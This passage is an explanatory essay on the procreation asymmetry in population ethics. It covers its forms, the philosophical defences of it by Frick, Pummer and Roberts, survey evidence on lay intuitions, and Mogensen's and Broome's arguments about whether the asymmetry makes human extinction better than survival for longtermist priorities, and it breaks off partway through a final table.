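# The procreation asymmetry and longtermism as the reduction of future suffering

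## What is the procreation asymmetry, and why does it matter for the far future?

The procreation asymmetry is the view that creating someone with a miserable life is bad or wrong, but creating someone with a happy life is neither an improvement nor a duty. It belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with how many people should exist and what their lives should be like. Philosophers have argued over the view since the late 1960s, at first mostly with parents and children in mind. It also matters for the far future. If humanity survives, an astronomically large number of people may still be born, so it matters a great deal whether their happiness is a reason to create them.

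Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes two buttons. Pressing the first would create a man named Zeke, who would live through sixty years of suffering with no happiness, without making anybody else better or worse off. Pressing the second would create Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Pressing Zeke's button is clearly wrong. Not pressing Eve's seems fine to many people, and Pummer's explanation is that nobody could complain about it, because if Eve never exists, nobody has missed out.

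Real lives mix happiness and suffering, so the view needs a way to sort them into good and bad. Lifetime welfare is how well a person's life goes overall. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, leaves open what goes into it. One philosopher may think that a good life needs some worthwhile accomplishment, while another may simply add up the good things. A life at the zero level is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Good lives are above that level and bad lives are below it. Many authors call these lives "happy" and "miserable" instead, but a "happy" life in this sense can contain a lot of pain. In Pummer's example, Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering.

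On the usual, whole-life reading of the asymmetry, Amy's happiness makes up for her six bad months and there is no objection to creating her. Happiness therefore has an odd status, which McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, describes well. The good things in a possible life have a "canceling function", since they weigh against the bad things in that same life, but no "reason-giving function": however large the surplus, it is no reason to create the person. McMahan finds this split "strikingly ad hoc" and admits that he cannot explain it. (There is also a momentary reading, on which Amy's six months count against the outcome whatever else her life contains.)

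### Two forms, and a strict and a weak version

The asymmetry can be a claim about value (axiological) or about duty (deontic). In the axiological form, adding a bad life makes an outcome worse, but adding a good life does not make it better. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, states the deontic form for a choice between creating nobody and creating some extra people, with no effect on anyone else. If the extra people would certainly have bad lives, one ought not to create them. If they would certainly have good lives, creating them is permissible but not required.

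Someone can accept the claim about duty without the claim about value. Pummer does roughly this. He doesn't comment on which outcomes are better, and he holds that even if beaming happy people onto an empty planet did improve the world, nobody would be under any moral pressure to do it. Broome interprets the idea that extra people are neutral as a claim about goodness and rejects it in that form, but he allows that a claim about duty might still hold. The difference matters for the far future because someone who accepts only the claim about duty can agree that a flourishing galaxy would be better than an empty one and still deny that anyone has to bring it about.

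On the strict version of the asymmetry, a good life adds nothing. On weaker versions it adds something, but less than an equally bad life takes away. The view allowed for both when it got its name. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, wrote that the prospect of a good life provides "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to create the person. His later paper concludes that the familiar moral difference between harming and failing to benefit supports only a weaker version. For a couple thinking about one child, it hardly matters which version is right. Broome describes a couple who stay childless because their own lives will go better that way. Few people think the couple are acting wrongly, and that verdict fits a weak, easily outweighed reason to create the child nearly as well as it fits no reason at all. (Broome himself thinks that people see no such reason.) But when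 a trillion possible lives are at stake, the weak reasons to create each one add up to a strong reason.

### Where the view comes from

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, answered a common objection to utilitarianism, the theory that morality is about promoting happiness. The objection was that utilitarians must have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness exceeds their misery. Narveson replied that classical utilitarians want everyone to be as happy as possible, which means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. A couple who never have a happy son have not failed to make him happy, because he does not exist. But a couple who knowingly have a miserable child break the duty to prevent suffering, because that child exists and suffers. In his last paragraph, Narveson said he did not think a universe with people in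 it would be morally better than one without, at least on utilitarian grounds.

Narveson (1973), in *Moral problems of population*, wrote the now widely quoted line that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". McMahan named this view "the Asymmetry" eight years later, in a review of a book of essays on future generations, and pointed out a problem with Narveson's defence of it. Narveson had claimed that being conceived can neither benefit nor harm a child, which explains why nobody has to conceive a happy child but also removes the obvious objection to conceiving a miserable one.

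### The contrast with total utilitarianism, and the non-identity problem

Narveson's opponents had in mind total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, whether the sum grows because existing people fare better or because there are more people. It is the standard example of a symmetric view, on which added happiness counts for an outcome as much as an equal amount of added suffering counts against it. Pummer once took a similar view in an earlier essay, *Adding Happy People*, where he held that there is about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives on other planets as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. His 2024 paper emphasizes a drawback of total utilitarianism, that it could require letting everyone now alive bear enormous losses merely so that the far future holds 10^40 happy people rather than 10^20.

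Person-affecting views are the main alternative. They share the idea that what matters is how particular people fare, not how much welfare the world contains. Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* contrasts an impersonal principle, "We ought to increase happiness," with a person-affecting one, "It is better to do what affects people for the better." The asymmetry fits person-affecting views based on complaints, since Zeke would have a complaint and an Eve who never exists would not. But McMahan's criticism of Narveson shows that caring about effects on people does not by itself imply both halves of the asymmetry.

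Person-affecting views have difficulty with choices that change who will exist. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines a woman, Clare, who could conceive now and have a child who will die of a disease at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. Yet the child she would have now would have a life well worth living, and waiting would give life to somebody else rather than a longer life to that child, so it is hard to say whom Clare wrongs by not waiting. This is the non-identity problem. Melinda Roberts, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, applies it to climate policy. Serious action on emissions would change when and how people conceive all over the world, and would very probably bring a different, better-off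 set of people into existence without making any particular future person better off.

On a narrow answer to the problem, Clare's having the first child is not worse, because it is worse for no one. On a wide answer it is worse, because the child she has is worse off than the other child would have been. Parfit defends a wide answer by counting a good life as a benefit to the person who gets it. He therefore rejects the asymmetry, and he thinks it would probably be very much worse if human history ended. But a wide answer need not go that far. Thomas sketches a view that compares equal numbers of people in two outcomes, regardless of who they are, and gives weight to any extra people only if their lives would be bad. Someone who holds this view has reason to want future generations to be well off, but not to want them to be numerous. Thomas also points out that many views, including narrow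 ones, will favour replacing bad future lives with good ones, since the people living the bad lives would have a complaint.

### The size of the future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, roughly a century or more from now, are the most important, or among the most important, features of the choices people make today. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) argue for this view from two premises, that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs and that the future is likely to be very big. They estimate its size cautiously. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. If ten billion people live in each century, and humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, the expected number of future people is 10^14 (a hundred trillion), more than ten thousand times the number alive now.

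In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider larger possibilities, using figures from another researcher, Newberry. Their table includes "digital life", meaning conscious artificial intelligence, because the leading theories of consciousness do not limit it to biological beings.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
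| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The rows differ so much in size that the largest scenario anyone takes even slightly seriously dominates the expected total. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, so the probabilities of the smaller futures hardly matter. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 expected lives as their main estimate and 10^14 for readers who distrust speculation about space and digital minds. These figures count all lives, whether good or bad, but the question that matters for the asymmetry is how many would be good.

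Suppose a project lowers the risk of near-term extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million. Eight billion people are alive today, so in expectation the project saves 80 of them from an early death. It also adds one hundred-millionth of all expected future lives. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that this is a million lives even on their restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, and 10^16 on their main estimate. For a total utilitarian who expects most of those lives to be good, the 80 people barely affect the total, so the case for preventing extinction rests almost wholly on people who do not exist yet.

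Suppose, for illustration, that one future life in a thousand is bad, and that good and bad lives lie equally far from zero. The million extra lives then include 999,000 good ones and 1,000 bad ones. A symmetric view strongly favors survival. A weak asymmetry that gives a good life a hundredth of the weight of a bad one still favors it, by 9,990 to 1,000. On the strict version, the 999,000 good lives count for nothing, which leaves the 80 people saved to weigh against the 1,000 bad lives. Holders of the strict version disagree about whether good lives can at least cancel bad ones, and the answer determines whether extinction is the better outcome.

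So the strict asymmetry removes the largest consideration in the usual argument for survival, while the weak asymmetry may leave it in place. Greaves and colleagues accept that on an asymmetric or person-affecting view extinction "would not be so bad" and might even be good. They deny that this defeats longtermism, because people can also influence how well a long future goes if there is one. Thomas similarly concludes that a great many views will support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

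The extreme version of that danger is an s-risk, short for suffering risk, which is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large compared with the other future suffering that people should expect and could do something about. The threshold therefore rises with the size of the future. If humanity's descendants fill the galaxy and much suffering is likely in any case, the misery of a billion people, though horrifying, may be too small to qualify. The Center, a research group that works on preventing such outcomes, distinguishes incidental s-risks, in which the suffering is a by-product of some large-scale goal, from intentional harm by beings who control vast resources.

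According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the worst of these outcomes seem much less likely than human extinction, which limits the value of preventing them for anyone who expects the long-term future to be very good on balance. This comparison matters far less to someone who gives good lives no weight, because nearly all the loss from extinction in the sum above came from good lives that would never be lived.

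## Why think that happy future lives add nothing?

The 999,000 good lives in that sum add nothing only if the strict asymmetry is true. Even then, they might offset the 1,000 bad lives, meaning that they cancel the badness of those lives without making the outcome positively better. Philosophers have explained the asymmetry in several ways, and these explanations differ on whether good lives can offset bad ones. This difference matters for the far future because some of the lives in it will almost certainly be bad.

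### Complaints

The simplest explanation is that an act is wrong only if it gives somebody a complaint. Zeke would have a complaint, but an uncreated Eve would not, since there can be no "ghostly" complaints, as Pummer puts it. Eve might be grateful if somebody did create her, but on this view that doesn't make it wrong not to create her. Pummer concedes that this treats complaints and gratitude asymmetrically, but replies that many people find it a compelling account of wrongness in general. That reply is fair if cases unlike Eve's also support the account.

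People often put the argument more loosely, saying that not creating Eve makes no one worse off. McMahan's objection to Narveson applies to this version. Creating Zeke doesn't make him worse off either, so the argument would also imply that there is no reason, for his sake, not to create him. Some early defenders of such views accepted this and added that there would be a duty to kill him painlessly as soon as he began to exist. McMahan answers that some miserable lives can't be ended until after great suffering, so there must be a reason not to start them.

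One response is to drop the comparison with never existing. Zeke's life is bad for him, whether or not it is worse for him than never existing, and that is enough to give him a complaint. Another is to keep the comparison but treat happy and miserable lives differently. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel defends the possibility that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, while a happy life is not better. He builds on a similar asymmetry about early death and on the idea of conditional goods, which are good only if some condition holds.

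A complaint view also needs a rule for whose complaints count. Suppose that only people who will in fact exist count. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) describes a case in which someone must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. If the agent creates J, only J's interests count, so the agent should have created K. If the agent creates K, the same reasoning implies that the agent should have created J. Either choice therefore turns out to be wrong. The sensible answer is to create J, and a complaint view can support it by comparing the complaints that each act would produce, regardless of which act will happen.

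If complaints are all that matter, good lives cannot offset bad ones. Pressing a button that creates a billion happy people and one slightly miserable person would produce one overall complaint and nothing to weigh against it.

### Losses that count only where the person exists

Melinda Roberts's variabilism, which Frick sets out in an appendix, reaches the same verdicts without denying that Eve misses out. On this theory, a person suffers a loss whenever agents could have given her more well-being than they did, even if she never exists in one of the outcomes being compared. So Eve suffers a loss if nobody creates her. But a loss has full moral weight if the person exists at some time in the outcome where she suffers it, and no weight if she never does. Eve's loss therefore has no weight, while Zeke's has full weight because it occurs in an outcome where Zeke exists.

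Gains need a rule as well. If Eve's gain from existing counted simply because she exists to enjoy it, there would be a reason to create her after all. Roberts therefore holds that a gain matters only when it avoids a loss that matters. It follows that variabilism is a non-offsetting view. In a colony of a million Eves and one Zeke, each Eve's gain avoids only a weightless loss, and Zeke's loss has nothing to set against it. (Happiness inside a single life still counts, since the size of a loss depends on the person's total well-being.)

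Frick objects that the rule about gains is ad hoc. Roberts defends the rule by saying that the alternative would fail to capture the asymmetry, which will not move anyone who doubts the asymmetry. The objection is a good one, but variabilism is still a consistent statement of the view. Roberts thinks the other side also has something left to argue for. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025), she accepts three of the points in McMahan's explanation of why extinction would be so bad, but argues that a critical fourth point, closely connected with the asymmetry, still lacks an argument.

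### Reasons that depend on the person's existence

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, thinks that earlier theories asked whose well-being matters when they should have asked how it matters. Total utilitarians treat well-being as something to promote, including by creating more people. Hardly anyone treats other values this way. Justice matters, for example, but it would be absurd to create people so that they can treat one another justly.

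His argument for the happy half of the asymmetry, in the 2014 version, runs roughly as follows.

1. It matters that people have well-being only because people themselves matter.
2. A person matters because she has moral status, which rests on features of hers, such as having interests and being able to choose ends.
3. Someone who never exists in an outcome has no features in that outcome.
4. So it is no cause for moral concern that she isn't happy there.
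5. If there were a moral reason to create her because she would be happy, ignoring it would be a cause for concern. So there is no such reason.

To explain the half of the asymmetry that concerns miserable lives, Frick compares having children with making promises. We have a reason not to make a promise we will be unable to keep, but being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it. Similarly, a climber without a working oxygen mask has a reason to stay off Everest, but having one is no reason to climb it. In each case, the action makes a standard apply. Failing to meet the standard is bad, but meeting it is no better than never having been subject to it.

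Frick puts the whole conditional inside the reason: there is a reason to see to it that, if one creates a child, its life is at least worth living. If the reason instead applied only once the child existed, it would come too late to count against creating a child whose life is bound to be miserable. Parents can comply with Frick's reason by having a child with a good life or by having no child. If a congenital disease rules out a good life, they can comply only by not having the child. If a good life is possible, both options remain open, and the parents have no reason to choose one over the other.

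A separate standard applies to each new person, and meeting Eve's standard does nothing towards meeting Zeke's. So on these conditional reasons alone, good lives also cannot offset bad ones. Frick still defends a concern for humanity's survival, but on the separate ground that humanity has final value.

This account has drawn more criticism than any other recent defence. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the 2020 paper as widely regarded as the best existing defence, but argues that it conflates two distinctions when it contrasts reasons to produce good states of affairs with reasons that concern particular people. Aaron (2022) argues that the proposed analogies fail, and that acting for people's sake does not rule out a reason to create them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find the account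 more plausible than its predecessors but conclude that it works only by appealing to a further, unexplained asymmetry.

Someone with a symmetric view should resist step 5. Even if nobody has cause to lament a world without Eve, in the world with Eve she exists, she matters, and her life is going very well. It's natural to count this in that world's favour, just as Zeke's misery counts against the world that contains him. Frick admits that the notion of a standard is lopsided, and relies on the five steps to show that the lopsidedness is not arbitrary. But those steps cover only the world without Eve. The analogy with promising does show that the asymmetry has a coherent and familiar structure, but the dispute is over whether happiness resembles a kept promise.

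### Reasons that permit without requiring

McMahan's puzzle, from the previous section, was why happiness should cancel the bad parts of a life and yet give no reason to create it. Pummer answers by adapting the philosopher Gert's 2003 distinction between a reason's power to require an action and its power to justify one. A consideration can defeat an obligation without creating one. Suppose that a boulder is about to crush a stranger, and you can stop it only by losing your own legs. The stranger's life gives you a strong reason to act, which would normally make it wrong not to. The prospect of losing your legs makes it permissible to refuse, but it doesn't oblige you to refuse, since you may still choose to make the sacrifice.

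Pummer applies this to welfare. The suffering in a possible life gives people a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness in it gives them only a permitting reason to create it. So people may create Amy, despite her six bad months, but they don't have to.

Unlike the other explanations, this one leaves room for one person's happiness to offset another's suffering. Pummer considers a button that would create both Albert, with sixty happy years, and Zara, with six months of suffering and no happiness. Many people think pressing it would be wrong, because Albert's happiness seems to do little for Zara. But if the button created billions of very happy people and one marginally miserable person, Pummer thinks pressing it would be permissible, and he suspects the same would be true even if the miserable person were Zeke. However, he thinks no number of marginally happy people would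 justify creating Zeke.

These verdicts are about what people may do, so they cannot show that the billions make up for Zeke in the sense that the outcome is no worse than an empty one. The boulder analogy also has a weakness. You may keep your legs because they are yours, and morality seems to give people some freedom to refuse large sacrifices. Eve's happiness neither harms nor benefits the person at the button, so something else has to explain why it can make an act permissible without making it required. Pummer would point to her gratitude, which brings the argument back to the asymmetry between gratitude and complaints.

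### Should there be a matching reason for good lives?

McMahan gives the most orderly version of the case for symmetry. Causing a miserable person to exist is bad for him, even though it isn't worse for him than never existing. We have a moral reason not to do what is bad for someone in this way, so we have a reason not to create him. The same reasoning applies to a happy person. Causing her to exist is good for her, and we have an equally strong reason to do what is good for someone in this way, so we have a reason to create her.

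The distinction between harming and failing to benefit is little help here, since it supports only the weak asymmetry. Frick adds that it doesn't fit the intuition either. The reason not to create a miserable person seems about as strong as the reason not to make an existing person equally miserable, but the reason to create a happy person, if there is one, seems far weaker than the reason to make an existing person equally happy. A general difference between harms and benefits would not explain why benefits count for less only when they involve creating a new person.

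Defenders make a stronger case when they point to the symmetry argument's implications. A whole life usually contains more good than the remainder of a life already begun. So if creating good and preserving it matter equally, the reason to have a happy child is usually stronger than the reason to save a stranger from death. McMahan finds this unacceptable. Giving priority to existing people makes the implication less extreme, but even on the weak asymmetry, creating enough happy people would outweigh saving a life. Frick mentions another problem, the Repugnant Conclusion. If extra good lives count, enough lives barely worth living could outweigh a loss to a population in which everyone is very well off.

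So the argument ends in a trade. The asymmetry lacks an agreed explanation, and its rivals have consequences that few people can believe. In 2009 McMahan allowed that only the asymmetry might capture our strongest intuitions, while calling the prospects for a compelling defence unpromising. Four years later, McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, argued that there is a moral reason to confer the benefit of existence, and that the hard problem is how to weigh it against benefits to existing people. (Benatar restores a kind of balance from the opposite direction, by denying that happiness cancels the bad parts of a possible life at all.)

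### Choosing between different future people

The non-identity problem is more serious for some defences of the asymmetry than for others. Clare's first possible child, who would die at forty, would have no overall complaint about being born. Variabilism finds nothing wrong with having that child, because the longer-lived child loses out only in a world where that child never exists, and such a loss has no weight. This is Frick's second objection to Roberts, and most readers will find it the more damaging one.

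Frick's solution is that we can have a reason to do one thing rather than another without having a reason to do either in itself. Anyone who is going to create a person has a reason to create the one whose life would go better. He again uses promises to support this. Suppose I could make a promise to A that I'd keep only in part, or the same sort of promise to B that I'd keep completely. I need not promise anybody anything, but if I do, I should make the promise to B. Like the view that Thomas sketches, this implies that we have a reason to make later generations better off, but not to make them more numerous.

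Pummer considers the happiness and suffering within each life. Suppose the options are to create nobody, to create Amy as before, or to create Bobby, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Amy's six months of suffering count against creating her. Her happiness can justify that suffering when the alternative is creating nobody, but not when the alternative is creating Bobby, who would be at least as happy. So creating Amy becomes wrong once creating Bobby is an option. This conclusion depends on Amy's suffering. If Amy would have forty purely happy years and Bobby sixty, the same principles would give no requiring reason to prefer Bobby.

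*A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron 2023) also offers a single explanation of both puzzles. Because there are several such proposals, non-identity cases no longer seem to refute the asymmetry. They still count heavily against its simplest defences, so defenders must say more about good lives than that they add nothing.

### What people say when asked

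Much of the debate relies on claims about what "most of us" think. Frick says that a decisive argument against symmetric views is in one sense unnecessary, because so many people find the asymmetry plausible. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested what lay people think in nine online experiments with 5,776 participants.

In two of the studies, Americans on average rated adding a happy person to a world as an improvement rather than as neutral. The 157 participants in the first study imagined a world of a million people with exactly neutral lives, then the arrival of someone with the best or the worst life imaginable. They rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The happy arrival averaged 5.06 and the unhappy one 3.08, about equally far from the midpoint. The second study, with 369 participants, used either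 an empty world or one containing ten billion neutral people. Ratings were further from the midpoint for the empty world (5.64 for the happy arrival and 2.38 for the unhappy one) than for the populated world (4.74 and 3.14), but in each case the two ratings were again about equally far from it.

An earlier survey by the economist Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, supports the same conclusion. Participants read about a couple considering another child. Nearly 75% thought the child's prospective happiness and suffering were both morally relevant to the decision, and 15% thought only the suffering was.

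Suffering did weigh more when participants judged whole populations. The researchers described a world of 1,000 people, some happy and some unhappy, and asked what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its nonexistence.

| Participants | Happy lives against unhappy lives | Average share of happy people required |
|---|---|---|
| 474, in two groups | Like falling in love, against like torture | 76% |
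| 356, in four groups | Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72% |
| (same study) | Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% |
| (same study) | Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% |
| (same study) | Mild happiness, mild suffering | 65% |
| 278, in two groups | Mild on both sides, explicitly equal in intensity | 62% |

The last row matters most, because participants in the other studies may have imagined the suffering as more intense. The most common answer in that row was 51%. None of these averages supports the strict asymmetry, because if good lives add nothing, no mixture of good and bad lives makes a world better than an empty one. Participants gave good lives positive weight, though less than they gave bad lives.

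The pattern changed when the numbers were on the scale of the far future. Another 789 participants chose between civilisations of different sizes, on a scale where 4 meant no preference and lower scores favoured the smaller one. They slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion (3.71). Their preference for the smaller number was much stronger when the people were unhappy (2.32). The extra nine billion happy lives therefore seemed to add nothing, or even to make the outcome worse. However, some participants mentioned overcrowding, which the instructions had ruled out.

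These questions all concern which outcomes are better, so they barely test the claim about duty. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people might think it forbidden to create an unhappy person, and good but optional to create a happy one. When they asked in preliminary studies about pushing a button to create a population, participants demanded more happiness. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that participants required, on average, roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The Center, an advocacy group, suggests that people might take a similar view of settling space, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this directly.

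The evidence should make philosophers slower to claim that everyone shares the asymmetry about value, but it is weaker evidence about whether the asymmetry is true. Stijn Bruers, who assessed the paper in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, had only weak confidence in the finding of symmetry, because he expects answers to depend on which other populations are available to choose from. Some answers were also hard to defend on any theory of what makes a population better, except one based only on average welfare. In one experiment with 482 participants, people on average preferred a civilisation with 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable and another 1,000 who suffered almost as badly to a civilisation with only the first 1,000.

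## Does the asymmetry make human extinction better than survival?

The philosopher Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that it does. He imagined the last few inhabitants of the Earth deciding whether to have children and carry on the human race. Among the billions of descendants they could have, a few would surely be miserable. The misery of those few would count against creating them, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing". So it would be better if the last inhabitants had no children. (To keep the case simple, assume that they would be equally happy either way.)

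Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if the asymmetry is a claim about which outcomes are better. Holtug's reasoning relies on what Frick calls the decomposition principle, which says that a bad change combined with a neutral change always makes an outcome worse. In the earlier illustration, survival added 1,000 bad lives and 999,000 good ones. If adding the good lives is neutral, the principle implies that survival makes the outcome worse. Mogensen argues that anyone who accepts the asymmetry already has a reason, independent of extinction, to reject this principle. The reason comes from a puzzle of Broome's about what it could mean for a good life to be neutral.

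### What "neutral" means

The asymmetry implies a principle of neutrality. If two populations differ only in that one contains extra people with good lives, neither is better than the other. This can't mean that they are equally good, although that is the obvious reading. Mogensen (2023) shows why in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, using two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. The numbers below are lifetime welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

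| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | – |
| Beom-seok added at 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Beom-seok added at 6 | 5 | 6 |

If adding a good life leaves an outcome exactly as good as before, then (5, 5) and (5, 6) are both exactly as good as (5, –), and therefore as good as each other. But the same two people exist in both, and (5, 6) is better for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea. That makes (5, 6) plainly the better outcome, so the equality reading fails.

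Broome's alternative is that the two populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Choices between careers are often like this. Someone may find that a job in law is neither better nor worse than a job in music. If the jobs were equally good, an extra hundred pounds a year would make the law job better, but usually it doesn't. Law with the extra money is better than law without it, yet neither is better or worse than music. Similarly, (5, 6) can be better than (5, 5) even though neither is better or worse than (5, –).

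Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, notes that this leaves two possibilities. The populations may not be comparable at all, or they may be related in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity. Frick prefers parity, though he thinks Broome's objections apply equally to both.

### Greedy neutrality

Incomparability avoids the contradiction, but it has a surprising consequence of its own.

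| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | – |
| Beom-seok added at 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Both at 4 | 4 | 4 |

The same two people exist in (5, 1) and (4, 4). In (4, 4) their total welfare is 8 rather than 6, and they share it equally, so (4, 4) seems clearly better than (5, 1). If (5, –) were better than (4, 4), it would also be better than (5, 1), which neutrality rules out. So (4, 4) is not worse than (5, –).

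That is odd, because (4, 4) differs from (5, –) in only two ways. Afryea has one unit less welfare, which is bad, and Beom-seok has a good life, which is supposed to be neutral. The neutral change has cancelled the bad one. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, since it is "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

Broome concludes that good lives can't be neutral. He finds the decomposition principle compelling, and he adds that greedy neutrality wouldn't give people what they wanted from neutrality. They wanted to judge road safety, for example, by its effects on the people whose lives it saves, without considering those people's descendants. They can't do that if the descendants can cancel the benefits of safer roads.

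Other philosophers, including Frick and Nebel, would rather give up decomposition. The career example gives them some support. Moving from music to law is neutral and losing a hundred pounds a year is bad, but moving to law at a hundred pounds less a year need not be worse than staying in music. Incomparability of any kind therefore involves a little greed, in that a neutral change can offset a small loss. Broome's point about road safety is harder to answer, because it depends on how much harm the neutral lives can offset.

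### The reply to Holtug

Mogensen's most direct argument against Holtug adapts Broome's case, following an unpublished paper by Tomi Francis. It adds a third person, Csaba.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | – | – |
| Two barely good lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A bad life and a good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Neutrality implies that (5, –, –) is not better than (5, 1, 1). But (5, −1, 5) seems better than (5, 1, 1), since Beom-seok loses two units and Csaba gains four, so (5, –, –) is not better than (5, −1, 5) either. Adding a bad life together with a good one therefore doesn't necessarily make the outcome worse, and Holtug can't infer that extinction is better merely because some future people would be miserable.

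How many bad lives a future can contain before extinction becomes better depends on how we compare outcomes in which the same people exist. Suppose we rank such outcomes by their total welfare. If a future's good and bad lives add up to a positive sum, that future is exactly as good as one in which the same future people share the sum equally. Each of them would then have a good life, so extinction is not better than either future. If the sum is negative, equal shares would give each of them a bad life, so extinction is better than both. On this assumption, someone who holds the asymmetry therefore agrees with total utilitarians about which futures are worse than extinction.

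If one life in a thousand is bad, and good and bad lives are equally far from zero in value, the sum is positive and extinction is not better than survival. Extinction would be better only if bad lives outnumbered good ones. For someone who gives extra weight to the worst off, a smaller share of bad lives would be enough.

People who hold non-offsetting views will reject this reasoning, but the step they must reject is awkward to deny. They think that (5, –, –) is better than (5, −1, 5), because Csaba's happiness can't cancel Beom-seok's misery. If they also accept neutrality, they must deny that (5, −1, 5) is better than (5, 1, 1). They must also deny that (5, −0.01, 1,000) is better than (5, 0.01, 1), even if a billion people share Csaba's good fortune. The same people exist in both outcomes of each comparison, yet no gain to others can make up for one person's tiny drop from just above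 the zero level to just below it.

They might accept this, reasoning that Beom-seok would have a complaint about his life at −0.01 and none at 0.01. But then a great deal depends on exactly where the zero level lies, which philosophers have found hard to define. Accepting this also means making a strong claim about how to treat a fixed set of people, which most people who find the asymmetry attractive never meant to do. Mogensen's argument doesn't refute non-offsetting views, since he says only that his middle step is plausible and consistent with the asymmetry. But it does show that these views need support beyond the asymmetry.

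### Why survival is hard to call better

If neutral lives can swallow bad things, they can swallow good things too. Mogensen shows this with another small change to the numbers.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | – |
| Afryea gains, Beom-seok added at 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Both at 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neutrality implies that (5, 5), where Afryea and Beom-seok both have welfare 5, is not better than (5, –), where Beom-seok never exists. But (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), since the same people have more total welfare and share it equally. So (6, 1) can't be better than (5, –), even though Afryea is better off and the only other difference is that Beom-seok has a good life.

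The gain can be much larger than one unit. Suppose Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 100 when Beom-seok is added at 1. In (5, 97), the same two people have slightly more total welfare and share it slightly more equally. If that makes (5, 97) better than (100, 1), then (100, 1) is not better than (5, –), because (5, 97) only adds a good life to (5, –), which is not an improvement under the asymmetry.

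The same reasoning applies to real catastrophes. If an asteroid were about to kill all eight billion people alive, deflecting it would save them and also lead to trillions of good future lives. If nobody would have children afterwards, deflecting it would obviously be better. But under the strict asymmetry about value, once the good future lives are included, saving the eight billion no longer makes the outcome better. Hardly anyone will believe this, and it seems a stronger objection to the strict asymmetry than Holtug's.

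An upper limit on neutrality would help a little. Frick mentions a version in which lives within a certain range are neutral and lives above it make the outcome better. If 97 is above the range, the comparison with (5, 97) fails. But this version gives up the strict asymmetry for the best lives, and it helps little in the asteroid case, because trillions of future people could each receive a tiny share of the extra welfare and stay within the neutral range.

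Mogensen concludes in a 2023 report that the asymmetry doesn't support extinction, but that people who accept it may be unable to say that survival is better, even if all future lives are well worth living. An abridged version of the report's discussion of population ethics appears as a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

### Can the available options change which outcome is better?

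In 2022 Frick proposed a way to avoid greedy neutrality. According to Mogensen, Frick holds that which of two outcomes is better can depend on which other outcomes are available.

| Available outcomes | Frick's verdict |
|---|---|
| (5, –) and (5, 1) | (5, 1) is not worse |
| (5, 1) and (4, 4) | (4, 4) is better |
| (5, –) and (4, 4) | (5, –) is better, since everyone in (4, 4) is worse off than everyone in (5, –) |
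| All three | (5, 1) is worse than (5, –), because choosing it would be unjust to Beom-seok, who could have had 4 |

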